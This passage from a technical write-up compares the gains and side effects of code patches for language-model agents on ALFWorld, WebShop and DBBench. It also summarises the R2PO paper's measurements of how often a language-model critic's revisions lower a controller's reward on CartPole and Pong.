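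The individual benchmarks show why the sum is misleading. In DBBench, the full patch gained 5.3 points, but removing the code at any one point reduced that gain by at most 1.6, probably because the code at different points does some of the same work. In ALFWorld, the losses from removing each piece of code separately add up to 14.1 points, more than the full gain of 11.4. In one ALFWorld patch, the code that ran after feedback tracked which stage of the task the agent had reached, and the hints before decisions depended on that stage. Removing the tracking would also make the hints less useful.

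### Narrow and broad interventions

A code patch can have a precise scope. In one batch of ten WebShop tasks, the agent often bought a product before choosing a required option such as its colour. The engineer wrote a rule that blocks the purchase if an option is missing or the price exceeds the budget, and asks the agent to choose again. Successes rose from two to five, including the two tasks the agent had solved before. The rule works like an override that only needs to detect a bad action, since the agent finds the better one itself.

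Broader patches had more side effects. In one ALFWorld batch, successes rose from one to six, but the patched agent failed the only task it had originally solved. Across ALFWorld, Harness-R1 raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.2%, but the rate on tasks with two objects fell from 47.5% to 39.3%.

Patches written by Gemini-3.5-Flash had the same weakness. They reduced ALFWorld success from 41.6% to 35.4%, and 21 of the 39 valid patches made their batch worse. In the worst batch, successes fell from seven to none. The patch replaced the agent's actions based on a guess about the current stage, which made the agent put down the first object before it had collected the second. The agent had handled this correctly without the patch.

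### How often a revision backfires

*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) measured how often a language model makes a policy worse while trying to improve it. In the paper's method, R2PO, a language model proposes the parameters of a small controller, which plays 20 episodes. The same model, prompted as a critic, reads a summary of those episodes and revises the parameters. The revised controller plays another 20 episodes, and R2PO keeps whichever version has the higher average reward.

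These controllers are policies for standard reinforcement learning tasks, but the language model finds them by searching for higher rewards, not by gradient descent. They have only ten parameters for CartPole and 18 for a simplified Pong. Unlike RIPPLE and Harness-R1, R2PO changes the policy's own parameters and keeps only the language model's weights fixed. Abu Hara and colleagues have not tested it on neural-network policies.

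They compared R2PO with two variants that give the critic different evidence. One shows it a single episode with a nearly average reward, while the other shows it the best, median and worst episodes. R2PO shows it the median episode and statistics for all 20 episodes. It also tells the critic to leave a policy almost unchanged if its average reward is already near the maximum, unless the statistics show a consistent failure.

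The researchers counted two kinds of harmful revision. In a "near-optimal break", the critic changes a policy that already works well, citing a risk that hasn't materialised, and performance falls. In a "surgical backfire", the critic changes one to three parameters in a way that suits the episode it reviewed but disrupts other episodes. The percentages are out of 1,000 revisions for each task and variant.

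| Task and result | One episode | Best, median and worst | R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, near-optimal break | 13.3% | 18.6% | 2.1% |
| CartPole, surgical backfire | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| CartPole, any fall in reward | 29.3% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Pong, near-optimal break | 10.5% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Pong, surgical backfire | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Pong, any fall in reward | 28.8% | 32.3% | 12.4% |

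R2PO greatly reduced both kinds of error. Part of the drop in near-optimal breaks probably comes from the rule to leave good policies alone, since the critic can't harm a policy it doesn't revise. The rule's contribution is unclear because the researchers report no backfiring rates for R2PO without it.

Even with R2PO, about one revision in eight lowered the measured reward. Some of these drops may be noise, since each score comes from only 20 episodes, but others were real and severe. In one CartPole revision, the critic made small, carefully argued changes to two parameters, and the average reward fell from 436 to 173.

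Abu Hara and colleagues attribute many failures to salience bias, a tendency to focus on the worst episode even when the policy usually does well. In one variant, the critic saw the best, median and worst episodes. It once revised a CartPole policy that averaged 497 out of a possible 500, changing several parameters to correct the worst episode, which had scored 446. The average fell to 9.55. In 76.6% of the CartPole revisions that lowered the reward under this variant, the critic had cited a worst episode that scored below the median.

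That percentage alone doesn't establish the bias, because the critic may cite the worst episode just as often when its revision helps. The Pong results are more informative. Revisions raised the average reward by 0.62 when the worst episode scored the same as the median, but reduced it by 0.35 when the median matched the best and only the worst was lower. Revising in response to a failure therefore worked better when the failure was typical of the policy.

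Testing each revision before accepting it also helped. When the critic saw one episode, the average CartPole reward over the search was 378 if its revision was always accepted and 416 if the better version was kept. With this check, a bad revision wastes little more than the 20 episodes needed to reject it.
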